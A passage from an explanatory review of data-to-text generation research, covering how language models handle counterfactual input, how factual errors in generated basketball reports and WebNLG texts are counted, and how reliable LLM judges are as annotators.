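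Nine models, all with downloadable weights, turned every set into text in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Their instructions were to include every fact, add nothing and preserve all dates and numbers. An LLM judge, Kimi K3, then scored each text for faithfulness to its triples from 1 to 5. These are the averages for the 912 factual sets that had both a counterfactual and a fictional version:

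| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Counterfactual input lowered scores by only 0.049 points. Language had a much larger effect, at least for the small models, which averaged 4.70 in English and 1.43 in Upper Sorbian.

In a few texts, a model overrode its data. One set of triples dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620. The same model rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born. When Kochelka and colleagues added an instruction to treat every triple as authoritative, even if it seemed false, average scores barely changed.

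The effect may be small partly because the models often hadn't learned the facts that the false data contradicted. When Kochelka and colleagues asked them to label each set as factual, counterfactual or fictional, the two large models were right 52% and 54% of the time, and the small ones did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. However, the large models scored 4.92 even on sets they had labelled counterfactual, compared with 4.94 on sets they had labelled factual, so whether they judged the data to be false seems to have made little difference to what they wrote.

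The task probably matters too. According to *Task Matters* (2025), models do worse when they have to give answers that contradict what they have learned, except in tasks that require no knowledge. Turning a triple into a sentence requires almost no knowledge, unlike answering a question from a retrieved document.

### How the judge changed the result

Kochelka and colleagues first used a different judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. In its scores for the same texts, counterfactual input lowered faithfulness by 0.177 points, between three and four times the drop in Kimi's scores. If they had used only DeepSeek, they could have concluded that models clearly write less faithfully from counterfactual data.

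The two judges' results differ by 0.128 points. A judge could produce that gap by taking one extra point off about one in eight counterfactual texts, which would be easy to miss in a spot check. DeepSeek also flagged many more unsupported statements than Kimi. For the large models, DeepSeek flagged them in 10.7% of texts from input the models had labelled counterfactual and 3.2% of texts from input they had labelled factual, compared with 0.7% and 0.6% for Kimi.

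To decide which judge to trust, the researchers scored 540 texts by hand, adjusted the judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to theirs, and then scored another 108 texts as a test. On these new texts, Kimi matched the human score in 71% of cases and DeepSeek in 48%. DeepSeek had done better on the first 540, with 55%, probably because the researchers had used it while adjusting the instructions.

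It is unclear why DeepSeek marked sentences down. Its instructions forbade it from doing so because a sentence was untrue. To test whether it did so anyway, the researchers asked the judge to label the sentences too, and it was no harsher than people on those it labelled counterfactual.

Kimi was also biased. Its scores were higher than the human scores by 0.35 points on factual texts but by only 0.16 on counterfactual ones. That difference of 0.19 is almost four times the effect Kimi measured. The bias may be smaller across the whole collection, because the hand-scored sample contained an unusually high share of poor texts, but it could still be that counterfactual input did not make the texts any worse.

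### Whether models mention a conflict

A text that is faithful to counterfactual data is still false, and Kochelka and colleagues' instructions did not allow the models to say so. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models mention a conflict between a document and their own knowledge when they are free to do so. The researchers chose questions on health, psychology and economics that all five of their models could usually answer correctly. For each question, another model wrote a convincing document supporting a wrong answer. The five models then received the question with the document, chose an answer and justified it in a few sentences. The test also included two existing sets of questions with misleading documents.

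Only about a third of the justifications mentioned the conflict. On all but one of the question sets, the models adopted the document's wrong answer more than half the time. They did so most often on the psychology questions, where they also mentioned the conflict least. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mentioned conflicts most often. Google's Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned them considerably more often in their reasoning, which chat services often hide, than in the justification shown to the user.

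Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer. Mentioning it may not have helped, since higher confidence in a fact could make a model more likely to do both. Every document in this test was wrong, so the test doesn't measure how often the same models would flag a correct document as wrong.

Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, found a similar gap in models that search and use tools over many steps. The models often detected a conflict early but then gave a wrong final answer without expressing any uncertainty. Adding an instruction often made them express uncertainty more, but somewhat reduced their accuracy.

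### Repeat, correct or report

A designer has to decide what a model should do when its source looks wrong. Repeating the source is easiest to justify when the source is newer or more reliable than the model's knowledge, as a share price from the last hour almost always is. It also makes errors easier to trace, because an editor who finds 2013 in both the text and the database knows where to fix it. The text can also name its source. "The USGS has reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake" would have been true on 21 June 2017, but most readers would still have believed that an earthquake had just happened.

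Silent correction gives readers accurate information when the model is right, as it was about 1620. Human editors often fix obvious slips, and the Weathernews forecasters sometimes corrected a forecast without correcting the data behind it. But the error stays in the database, and the next text may repeat it. When the model is wrong, it replaces a correct figure with a wrong one without any sign of the change. This makes silent correction hard to justify in news, where the model has often never seen the correct figure.

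Reporting the conflict preserves the source's figure and the reason for doubt. A note that the 32-cent forecast seemed to predate the split would have given an AP editor all the information needed. But editors need time to check such notes. The AP was publishing more than 3,000 automated earnings stories a quarter in 2015, so a model that flagged 5% of them would have produced at least 150 queries a quarter. Editors can manage that if many of the queries are justified, but they will stop reading them if nearly all are false alarms. Checking also delays publication, and people near a real magnitude 6.8 earthquake need the news at once.

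For most automated news, it is probably best for code to block impossible values, such as future dates, and for the model to report other possible errors to an editor without changing any figures. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that designers shouldn't count on the model to mention such errors unprompted in the story. It would be safer to require the model to answer separately whether anything in the data looks wrong, and to show the editor its answer before publication.

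## Basketball reports and the counting of factual errors

A neural network that learns to write from examples has no fixed slots like those in Lede AI's templates, so it can put any name or number anywhere. In the 2010s researchers trained such networks on data paired with existing texts, hoping to avoid writing rules by hand. The networks did well on short weather forecasts but made about twenty factual errors per basketball report, a task that requires choosing a few dozen facts from several hundred.

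### Forecasts that a program had probably written

Some of the early optimism came from results on WeatherGov, a collection of about 22,000 short forecasts from a US government website, paired with the weather data they describe. By 2016 a neural network had scored above 60 out of 100 on these forecasts by BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text.

Reiter argued in *You Need to Understand your Corpora! The Weathergov Example* that a rule-based system had probably produced most of the forecasts, perhaps with some editing by people. The researcher who had collected the forecasts agreed that this was likely. If so, the networks had reconstructed hand-written rules rather than learned to write like human forecasters. Reconstructing rules is probably much easier, because a program uses the same words for the same data, whereas the Weathernews forecasters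 disagreed even about when evening begins.

### Box scores and journalists' reports

*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) introduced a harder test, RotoWire. It pairs about 4,900 professionally written reports of NBA games with their box scores, which are tables of statistics for each player and team. A report averages 337 words and a game has 628 records, such as Russell Westbrook's 50 points. The researchers also tried a larger collection of reports by fans, but every network did badly on it, presumably because fans often wrote about things that weren't in the tables.

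To score the results, they trained another network to extract facts from a report. It looks for a name and a number in the same sentence and predicts how they are related, for example that 50 is the number of points Westbrook scored. Let G be the facts extracted from the generated report, H those extracted from the journalist's report, and T the facts in the table. Then

fact precision = |G ∩ T| / |G|

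selection precision = |G ∩ H| / |G|

selection recall = |G ∩ H| / |H|

A third measure compares the order of facts in the two reports by counting the insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps needed to turn one sequence into the other.

Fact precision measures faithfulness, but only for facts the extractor can recognise. The other scores measure a report against the journalist's choices, as MASI did with the clinicians' summaries for BT-45, even though there are many good ways to report a game.

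For comparison, Wiseman and colleagues wrote a template that produced eight sentences: one about the result, one for each of the six highest scorers, and one about the teams' next games. The table compares it with their best network and with a later network that planned its content first:

| | Template | Network | Network with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct facts per report | 54 | 24 | 34 |
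| Fact precision | 99.9% | 74.8% | 87.5% |
| Selection precision | 27.0% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Selection recall | 58.2% | 36.2% | 51.2% |
| Order (100 = same as the journalist) | 14.9 | 15.4 | 18.6 |
| BLEU | 8.5 | 14.2 | 16.5 |

Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2018) report these scores in *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning*. They found and fixed a bug in the scoring code, which had ignored numbers written as words.

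The template was poor at choosing content. It gave the same eight statistics for every player, so almost three-quarters of its facts did not appear in the journalist's report. It also ended every report by saying that one team would next play the Dallas Mavericks at home and the other would visit the Bulls. That must have been false for nearly every game, but the sentence contains no statistics for the extractor to check, so the template still scored 99.9%.

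The network's mistakes were more varied. One report described the Utah Jazz as beating the Houston Rockets in Salt Lake City and gave both teams the same win-loss record. It then described the Rockets as winning at home, partly because they were able to "out-rebound the Rockets 49 - 49". The network still scored well above the template on BLEU because its wording was closer to a journalist's.

### A plan before the text

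Puduppully and colleagues brought back a separate stage for content selection. Their first network reads the table and produces a plan, which is an ordered list of table cells. A second network writes the report from the plan and can copy values from it. If r is the table, z a plan and y the report, the probability of a report is

p(y|r) = Σ p(z|r) p(y|r,z)

where the sum runs over all possible plans. In practice the program searches for the most probable plan and writes from that one. RotoWire has no plans to learn from, so the researchers obtained them by running the fact extractor on the journalists' reports.

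The plan raised fact precision by almost 13 points and selection recall by 15. When the researchers instead gave the second network plans taken from the journalists' reports, selection recall rose from 51% to 86%, but fact precision rose only from 87.5% to 89.2%. The better plans improved the choice of facts but did little to stop the network from misstating them. Some of the remaining errors may have come from the extractor, since even the journalists' reports had scored only 92% in the original study.

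The second network could also add claims that weren't in the plan, which the wording stage of a classical pipeline can't do. In a report of Boston's 104–88 loss to Golden State, it correctly gave Isaiah Thomas 18 points and Avery Bradley 17, then wrote that the rest of the Celtics had combined for seven, when they had scored 53.

### Marking errors one by one

Nobody had yet counted all the errors in these reports, so a precision of 87.5% may make them seem more accurate than they were. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) presents a method for counting them. Annotators mark each wrong word or phrase and put it in one of six categories: number, name (which includes places and days of the week), word, context, not checkable, or other. A context error is a phrase that isn't false itself but leads the reader to a false conclusion.

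Three people annotate each report independently, and a researcher keeps the errors that at least two of them found. Marked phrases may not overlap. If there are several ways to correct a sentence, annotators should choose the one that marks the fewest errors. Suppose a report says Lou Williams had 30 points and six rebounds, but he had 14 points and one rebound, and the reported figures were Solomon Hill's. Marking both numbers would count as two errors and marking the name as only one, so annotators should mark the name.

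Thomson and Reiter illustrate the method with a passage assembled mostly from real outputs. It says that the Memphis Grizzlies beat the Phoenix Suns 102–91, which is correct, after a strong first half. Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and Isaiah Thomas added 15. The annotated errors are:

| Marked words | Category | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the Grizzlies' losses) | number | 0 |
| Monday | name | Wednesday |
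| Talking Stick Resort Arena | name | US Airways Center |
| strong (first half) | word | the Grizzlies played poorly |
| out-scored (the Suns) | word | the Suns scored more |
| 59 | number | 46 |
| 42 | number | 52 |
| leading (the Grizzlies) | word | Mike Conley led with 24 points |
| Isaiah Thomas added | context | Thomas played for the Suns |
| averaging 19 points on the season so far | not checkable | |

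These four sentences contain ten errors. Four of the errors come from one false idea, that the Grizzlies won the first half 59–42. Swapping the team names would correct "strong" and "out-scored", but both names and both numbers would then need marking, so these would still count as four errors.

Sometimes the rule is hard to apply. One network generated a sentence about a nonexistent player, Dwyane Dragic. An annotator who took him to be Goran Dragic marked seven errors in the sentence, while another who took him to be Lou Williams marked nine. In a rule-based system, the content plan would show which player the sentence was about.

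The method also differs from a test of faithfulness, because annotators check reports against what happened, not against the system's input. If a network with no fixture list correctly guesses a team's next opponent, annotators don't count an error. The networks apparently made few such lucky guesses. Thomson and Reiter think checking against what happened is closer to what users want, and it lets annotators use any reliable source.

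### Errors per report

In the first trial, annotators found 418 errors in 21 reports. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, describe a larger count of 30 reports from each of three networks and 40 by journalists. They left out games that also appeared in the training data, a flaw in RotoWire that *Learning to Select, Track, and Generate for Data-to-Text* (2019) had pointed out. These are the average numbers of errors per report:

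| | Name | Number | Word | Context | Not checkable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiseman and colleagues' network | 6.50 | 10.33 | 6.30 | 0.17 | 1.03 | 24.33 |
| Network with a plan | 5.67 | 7.50 | 4.37 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 18.80 |
| A later network, from 2020 | 5.53 | 4.67 | 4.63 | 1.13 | 0.83 | 16.83 |
| Journalists | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 3.25 | 4.83 |

Most of the journalists' total consists of statements that annotators couldn't check because the journalists knew things that weren't in the data. Many of these statements are probably true. Excluding them, the journalists made 1.58 errors per report. One journalist transposed digits and gave a player 43 minutes on court instead of 34. The networks learned from the journalists' reports, so they also learned to write about winning streaks and season averages for which they had no data.

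The plan reduced errors by 23%, a smaller improvement than the one in fact precision. The precision scores imply roughly eight wrong facts per report without a plan and five with one, but people found about 24 and 19. Thomson and Reiter checked the extractor against their annotations and found that it caught 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors, and could not detect other kinds. For example, it missed a false first-half score because the table gave points only by quarter and for the whole game.

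Thomson and Reiter estimate that a published sports story should have fewer than one error, and preferably 0.1. For medical reports that support decisions about treatment, they suggest fewer than 0.001.

### A competition to replace the annotators

Annotating a 300-word report cost about $30, so in 2021 Thomson and Reiter invited researchers to find the errors more cheaply. The organisers gave entrants 60 annotated reports, then tested the entrants' methods on 30 others containing 622 errors. Recall is the share of those 622 errors that a method found, and precision is the share of its reported errors that were real.

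| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and classifiers, then a person | 84% | 88% |
| The same rules and classifiers alone | 50% | 33% |
| Best automatic method | 69% | 76% |
| Second automatic method | 52% | 49% |
| Third automatic method | 8% | 31% |

The best automatic method used rules to write true sentences about the game, picked those most similar to the sentence being checked, and gave them with that sentence to a trained model, which marked the errors. Rules were thus useful for checking reports, even though they were too stiff for writing them. The method found about three-quarters of the name and number errors and half of the word errors, but no context errors.

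All the automatic methods missed the same 84 errors. Of these, 26 involved comparisons between two teams, and 14 involved the phrase "only other", as in the claim that someone was the only other player on his team to score ten points. To check that claim, a program must identify who else scored ten and check whether the report has already mentioned them. In *Generation Challenges* (2021), the organisers called the entries "a major advance", which seems fair given how little the earlier extractor had caught.

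### Language models and play-by-play data

All of those networks are now obsolete. In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) gave two general-purpose language models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, a harder version of the task, summarising a game from a log of more than 450 plays. The study used 30 games from December 2024 and January 2025, balanced between close games and easy wins. Both models came out before that season began, so they couldn't have learned the results in training.

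Each model received each game in three formats. The first was the original, unstructured log, with entries such as "L. James makes 3-pt jump shot from 25 ft". The second was a table, made by using rules to split each play into columns, including the player, action, outcome and score. The third put the same details into JSON, a format of nested, labelled fields. The JSON version was five or six times as long as the log.

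One researcher marked the errors in all 180 summaries, using a version of Thomson and Reiter's method that separated factual mistakes in wording from unsupported opinions such as "pivotal moment". She or he found 3,312. The average numbers of errors per 100 words were:

| | Unstructured | Table | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.05 | 3.20 | 2.17 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.04 | 2.92 | 2.14 |

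JSON reduced errors by 69% for Llama and 65% for Qwen. Because every game appeared in all six combinations of model and format, Sundararajan and colleagues could use a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares results within the same game. Format had a very large effect (p < 10⁻²⁶, partial η² = 0.81), while partial η² for the choice of model was only 0.06. Partial η² is the variation due to a factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. Follow-up tests found significant differences between all three formats, but the two models differed significantly only on unstructured input.

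These results don't isolate the effect of structure. The original log had only initials and surnames, while the other formats gave full names. Working from the log, Qwen included two players who belonged to neither team in a game, and full names might have prevented this even without a table. The researchers also adjusted the instructions for each format. Still, the results are convincing evidence that a small amount of rule-based data interpretation before the model starts writing can prevent more than half of its errors.

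Llama often worked out figures that the log didn't state, such as a run of ten unanswered points, and often got them wrong. It also calculated players' totals despite instructions not to. Rules written in code could have supplied these figures. Both models occasionally credited stars such as LeBron James with baskets that lesser-known teammates had scored, which suggests that what the models had learned in training influenced their reports.

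At the JSON error rates, a Llama summary of typical length would contain about nine errors, and a Qwen summary about eleven. The journalists made about 0.5 errors per 100 words, not counting uncheckable statements, but they had an easier task and the annotators of their texts didn't mark opinions separately. Current models are much stronger than these two and would presumably do better. Sundararajan and colleagues planned to extend the work to ice hockey and to build an LLM judge, but there doesn't seem to be a comparable count for 2026 models.

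### Fluency and trained readers

Fluent prose didn't really hide the early networks' errors, though people often draw that general lesson from this history. In Puduppully and colleagues' comparison, readers rated the template's grammar at least as highly as either network's, and a reader can doubt that a team out-rebounded itself without checking the box score. The scoring methods hid more than the prose did, since style raised BLEU scores and the extractor missed most of the errors.

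The language models' mistakes are harder to spot. Qwen described a jump shot as a layup, and wrote that a Lakers three-pointer had tied a game when it had not. Both statements are plausible, so a reader would have to check the log to find the errors. Better prose clearly removes some of the clues that a statement is wrong, though none of these studies tested whether it makes readers miss more errors.

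There is better evidence that counting errors requires suitable readers. Of 18 people who tried Thomson and Reiter's qualifying exercise, ten made no real effort and four others found fewer than 70% of the known errors. The three who took the job knew basketball well. In the larger study, each annotator found between 82% and 87% of the confirmed errors, and any two together found at least 96%. These figures are slightly inflated because the annotators had helped to create the list of confirmed errors. However, when Thomson and colleagues planted 355 simple errors in the journalists' reports, at least two of the three annotators found 94% of them.

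Even suitable readers agree much more about some kinds of error than others. A second annotator checked nine of Sundararajan and colleagues' summaries. Both annotators marked 96% of the number errors that either one marked, compared with 57% of the factual mistakes in wording and 31% of the opinions. A report's error count therefore depends partly on who reads it, especially if most of its numbers are right.

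### LLM judges as annotators

Human annotators are slow as well as fallible. Each play-by-play summary took 30 to 60 minutes to check, and one qualified annotator withdrew because of the time involved. LLM judges can do this work far more cheaply, and they are arguably now good enough.

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with people at marking errors in weather forecasts, football reports, phone descriptions and translations. Agreement between models and people was only moderate, but the models could agree with people about as well as screened crowdworkers agreed with one another, and they made mistakes at a similar rate. Like human annotators, the models needed proper instructions. When the researchers removed the detailed guidelines from one model's prompt, its agreement with their own annotations fell from 0.20 to 0.11 on a scale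 from 0 to 1. Asking it to reason step by step also made it worse, because its reasoning led it to dismiss real errors.

More recent scores are higher but still look poor. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) tested detectors on 6,461 texts in which people had marked the unsupported words. On texts written from structured data, GPT-5-mini scored an F1 of 0.53, and a much older model trained on similar examples scored 0.65. The trained model did much worse on most other kinds of text, while GPT-5-mini was more consistent. GPT-5-mini's overall score rose from 0.50 to 0.69 when it only had to identify the sentences containing errors.

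Deciding where an error begins and ends is part of the difficulty. Suppose a report says that a team will play "on the road" when its next game is at home. If a person marks only "road" and the judge marks all three words, recall is 100% but precision is 33%, so F1 is 50%, even though both found the same error. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of such tests, warns that differences in boundaries can substantially change the results. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), the average F1 was 44% when a program matched the marked words and 37% when a language model did. The two methods ranked the detectors in nearly the same order, so either can be used to choose the best detector, but neither gives a dependable error rate.

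People don't reach an F1 of 1.0 either. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that when human annotators marked errors in translations, their F1 with one another was at most 0.51. On most kinds of error, they agreed with one another more than language models agreed with them, but one model, Qwen3.5, was better than people at recognising passages without errors. An F1 of 0.5 might therefore be close to the best possible for translation, but it would be poor for basketball reports, where annotators can settle most disputes by checking the box score.

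A fairer test of a judge on basketball reports would count the errors it finds without penalising slightly different boundaries, and would report each category separately. A judge that reliably found wrong names and numbers could replace much of the human work even if it missed context errors. Researchers would still need to check it against trained readers before using it to measure small differences, because two judges' estimates of an effect in the Czech and Slovak texts differed by more than the effect itself.

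Sivaprasad and colleagues recommend similarly detailed annotation for RAG. The cheapest reliable method for both RAG and basketball reports may resemble the best entry in the 2021 competition, in which software marked possible errors and a person made the final decisions. That person should also read some of the unmarked text, because errors the software misses would otherwise go uncounted.

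## Database facts turned into sentences

A basketball report leaves out most of the box score, so anyone judging its omissions has to decide what the reader needed. Researchers have also studied a simpler task, in which the program receives a handful of triples and only has to put them into words. The text must state every triple and nothing else, so anyone can count omissions and additions by comparing it with the input.

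Much of this research uses WebNLG, a collection of triples from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Each set of triples comes with texts that people wrote to express it. Lango and Dušek give an example about a car:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Pontiac Rageous | production start year | 1997 |
| Pontiac Rageous | assembly | Michigan |
| Pontiac Rageous | production end year | 1997 |

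A suitable text would be "The Pontiac Rageous was first made in Michigan in 1997 and last produced in 1997." Leaving out Michigan would be an omission. A language model might mention that the Rageous was a concept car, which would be true but still an addition.

Other cases are less clear. "The Pontiac Rageous was made in Michigan in 1997" arguably covers both years, but a strict checker would mark the end year as missing. Even the first text goes slightly beyond the triples, which don't establish that the earliest cars came from Michigan.

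### Errors by type of system

Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi (2024), in *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems*, compared 15 systems on the 2020 WebNLG English test set, which has 1,779 inputs of one to seven triples. Three used rules or templates, ten were neural networks trained for the task, and two were language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, with no special training. Fifteen annotators each marked 30 texts, two from each system.

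The annotators looked for three kinds of error. An omission is content in the input that no words in the text were meant to express. An addition is a word or phrase that corresponds to nothing in the input, and a repetition is content that the text states twice without a reason in the input. They found 622 errors in the 450 texts. These are the average numbers per system, each for 30 texts:

| | Omissions | Additions | Repetitions | All errors |
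|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules or templates (3 systems) | 13.0 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 32.0 |
| Trained neural networks (10 systems) | 21.3 | 19.6 | 2.1 | 43.0 |
| Language models (2 systems) | 18.5 | 29.0 | 0.5 | 48.0 |

The rule-based systems did best but still averaged about one error per text, which seems high for programs that fill in templates. Strict marking explains part of this. If a text left out a whole triple, annotators counted three omissions: the subject, the relation and the object. If a text had "youth team" where the input had "youth club", they counted one omission and one addition, and they did the same when a system shortened "AC Hotel Bella Sky Copenhagen" to "hotel bella sky copenhagen". The counts are therefore higher than the number of facts a reader would miss or get wrong.

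This double marking also weakens one of the study's conclusions. Systems with more omissions tended to have more additions (a correlation of 0.715), and Huidrom and colleagues suggest that neural systems may compensate for missing content by adding something else. But if one wrong word counts as both an omission and an addition, the two totals will rise together even without compensation.

The averages also hide large differences within each group. The systems with the fewest errors (25) and the most (86) were both trained neural networks. The three rule-based systems had 27, 33 and 36. GPT-3.5 had no more omissions than the average rule-based system but one and a half times as many additions. Small differences between systems mean little because each system had only 30 texts and only one annotator read each text. Both language models are also now very old.

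The systems as a whole made more errors on categories missing from the training data, such as films. Omissions rose from 0.14 per triple on familiar categories to 0.30 on unfamiliar ones. Additions rose much less, from 0.20 to 0.25.

### False and invented facts

In 2024 GEM, a research initiative on evaluating generated text, held a competition using triples from DBpedia, as in WebNLG, and newly collected ones from Wikidata, a similar database with different relations. Each input had a true, a counterfactual and a fictional version, the same three kinds that Kochelka and colleagues later used for Czech and Slovak facts. In an example from *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025), the true triple gives Barack Obama's birth year as 1961, the counterfactual one gives Lady Gaga's as 1961, and the fictional one gives the birth year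 of an invented person, Wonyer Lator, as 4397.

At least two crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 7 for whether it included all the information, whether it included only that information, and whether it was grammatical and fluent. These are the average scores for English texts from DBpedia triples, with all three versions combined:

| System | Design | No omissions | No additions | Grammar | Fluency |
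|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | Rules and Mixtral, a language model | 5.75 | 5.50 | 5.96 | 5.89 |
| RDFpyrealb | Rules only | 5.72 | 5.47 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | Rules and Mistral 7B | 5.48 | 5.48 | 5.83 | 5.73 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | Mistral 7B | 5.44 | 5.38 | 5.88 | 5.82 |
| DCU-ADAPT-modPB | Flan-T5, then GPT-4 | 5.33 | 5.62 | 6.21 | 6.12 |
| OSU CompLing | Llama 2 7B | 4.77 | 4.64 | 5.21 | 5.29 |
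| DCU-NLG-Small | Rules, then a small neural network | 4.59 | 4.50 | 5.30 | 5.25 |

RDFpyrealb, the only system made entirely of rules, was one of the two best at including everything, but its prose was the worst. DCU-NLG-Small also used a hand-written grammar, then had a small neural network paraphrase the result to make it read better. Its texts were more grammatical than RDFpyrealb's, but it came last for both omissions and additions. The paraphrasing is a plausible cause, because a network that rewrites a correct sentence can lose or change a fact in it. It may not account for the whole gap, since the two systems also had different grammars.

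The next table gives the scores for "no additions" by version, for the six systems that also handled the Wikidata triples:

| System | True | Counterfactual | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 |
| RDFpyrealb | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 |
| OSU CompLing | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.24 |

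RDFpyrealb's scores barely changed on counterfactual facts, as expected from a program that has no information about whether a fact is true. If the raters had marked sentences down for being false, its scores should have fallen too. The other systems' drop of 0.28 to 0.57 points is therefore probably a real loss of faithfulness. Kochelka and colleagues found a much smaller effect with newer models.

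RDFpyrealb had more trouble with the unfamiliar relations in Wikidata. Its scores fell from 5.72 to 5.42 for omissions and from 5.47 to 5.00 for additions. SaarLST and DipInfo-UniTo did better on Wikidata than on DBpedia. A language model can usually generate a plausible wording for a relation from its name, but a rule-based program needs a rule for it.

The human raters may have been too hard on RDFpyrealb. Four LLM judges ranked it higher for accuracy than people did, and Sedoc and colleagues suggest that its awkward prose influenced the human raters. But awkward prose can't explain why, on true DBpedia facts, the raters gave WebNLG's human-written texts lower scores than RDFpyrealb's for both omissions (5.14 against 5.74) and additions (5.05 against 5.41), since they found the human texts more grammatical. Many studies score systems by their similarity to these human texts, so a system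 could lose points for including every fact.

The LLM judges ranked the systems in nearly the same order as people did, but they gave much higher scores, often the maximum of 7. This makes them more useful for choosing between systems than for estimating how often a system makes mistakes.

### Triples lost before the writing

DCU-ADAPT-modPB, the system that used GPT-4, scored highest for avoiding additions, although its lead over the next three systems was not significant. It came only fifth of seven for omissions. For English, Flan-T5, an older and much smaller model, put the triples in order and grouped them into sentences, and GPT-4 then wrote the text from this plan. Huidrom, Osuji and colleagues (2025) read some of the plans to look for the cause of the omissions. They report in *DCU-ADAPT-modPB at the GEM’24 Data-to-Text Task* that Flan-T5 had occasionally dropped triples, so GPT-4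 never received them. They did not count how often this happened.

In a classical pipeline, a rule determines which facts to leave out, but Flan-T5 was supposed to include every fact. Since the plan should contain the same facts as the input, a short program could probably have compared the two and sent incomplete plans back.

The team describes its result as part of a persistent trade-off, in which systems that restrict a language model to reduce additions also lose content. The competition gives only limited support for this. SaarLST also combined rules with a language model and did well on both measures. DCU-ADAPT-modPB's omissions seem to have come at least partly from one weak component that a better model or a simple check could replace.

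### From 2024 to 2026

In early 2024, language models without special training were not accurate enough to describe data without human supervision. In *Beyond Reference-Based Metrics*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) tested three open 7-billion-parameter models on 100 inputs from each of five areas: weather, mobile phones, ice hockey, health statistics and Wikidata facts. Human annotators found at least one error in 80% of the models' texts, and GPT-4, used as a judge, found errors in 91%. For texts written by GPT-3.5, the figures were 60% and 75%.

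Only the Wikidata task resembles WebNLG, since the other four require the model to select content from longer data. The errors on Wikidata were mostly additions. Annotators found an average of 1.54 statements per text that they couldn't check against the data, but only 0.12 that contradicted it.

Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, published in August, used the same collection of inputs with newer models. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the average numbers of errors per text were:

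| Model | Wikidata facts | Weather forecasts | All five areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.45 | 2.53 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3 32B, trained on WebNLG | 0.09 | 1.86 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.74 | 6.10 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, trained on WebNLG | 0.37 | 16.66 | 4.66 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, trained on a larger model's texts | 0.10 | 4.47 | 1.17 |

These figures are errors per text, not the share of texts with an error, so they can't be compared directly with the 80%. But every flawed text contains at least one error, so an average of 0.12 means that at most 12 of GPT-4.1's 100 Wikidata texts were flawed.

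Kasner and Dušek also reported that GPT-4 found an average of 3.35 to 3.80 errors per text for the three open models across all five areas, and 2.32 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4.1's 0.57 is about a quarter of GPT-3.5's average. The change of judge may explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it, because when people and GPT-4 judged the same GPT-3.5 texts in 2024, their counts differed by less than a factor of two. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and stronger models have since replaced it.

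Training on WebNLG's 39,890 pairs of triples and texts helped the larger Qwen model even with other kinds of data, reducing its errors in four of the five areas. But the same training nearly tripled the small model's errors on weather forecasts. Practice at restating a few triples may prepare a small model poorly for weather data, where it has to summarise inputs of thousands of tokens.

Song and colleagues got much better results from the small model by training it on texts that the larger model wrote for inputs of the new kinds. They also removed parts of some inputs to create shorter, easier examples. A model can reduce its errors by leaving content out, so they asked two LLM judges how much of the relevant content the texts covered. The small model covered more after this training than without training or with WebNLG alone, so omitted content doesn't explain its lower error count.

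### Language models that write the rules

A language model can also write a program once, which then generates all the texts. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* describes an early version of this approach, in which Llama 3 70B wrote a short rule for each training example that the existing rules didn't fully cover. This produced 3,408 rules, each for a particular combination of relations. The model then wrote about 110,000 more rules for examples it had invented, but these hardly changed the scores.

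These rules did not prevent unsupported statements. In a check of 75 texts, annotators found major unsupported statements in 13% of the program's texts, compared with 7% when Llama 3 wrote the texts itself. The researchers suspect that errors accumulated, because the model had invented many of the example texts and could also make mistakes in the rules. The test for the rules may also have contributed, since a rule passed only if it reproduced the example text almost letter for letter. If that text contained a detail that wasn't in the triples, the easiest way to pass was to write the detail into the rule.

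Lango and Dušek's later method has no human-written texts to reproduce. It divides the work among five agents. Four are language models with different instructions, and the fifth combines ordinary software with a language model.

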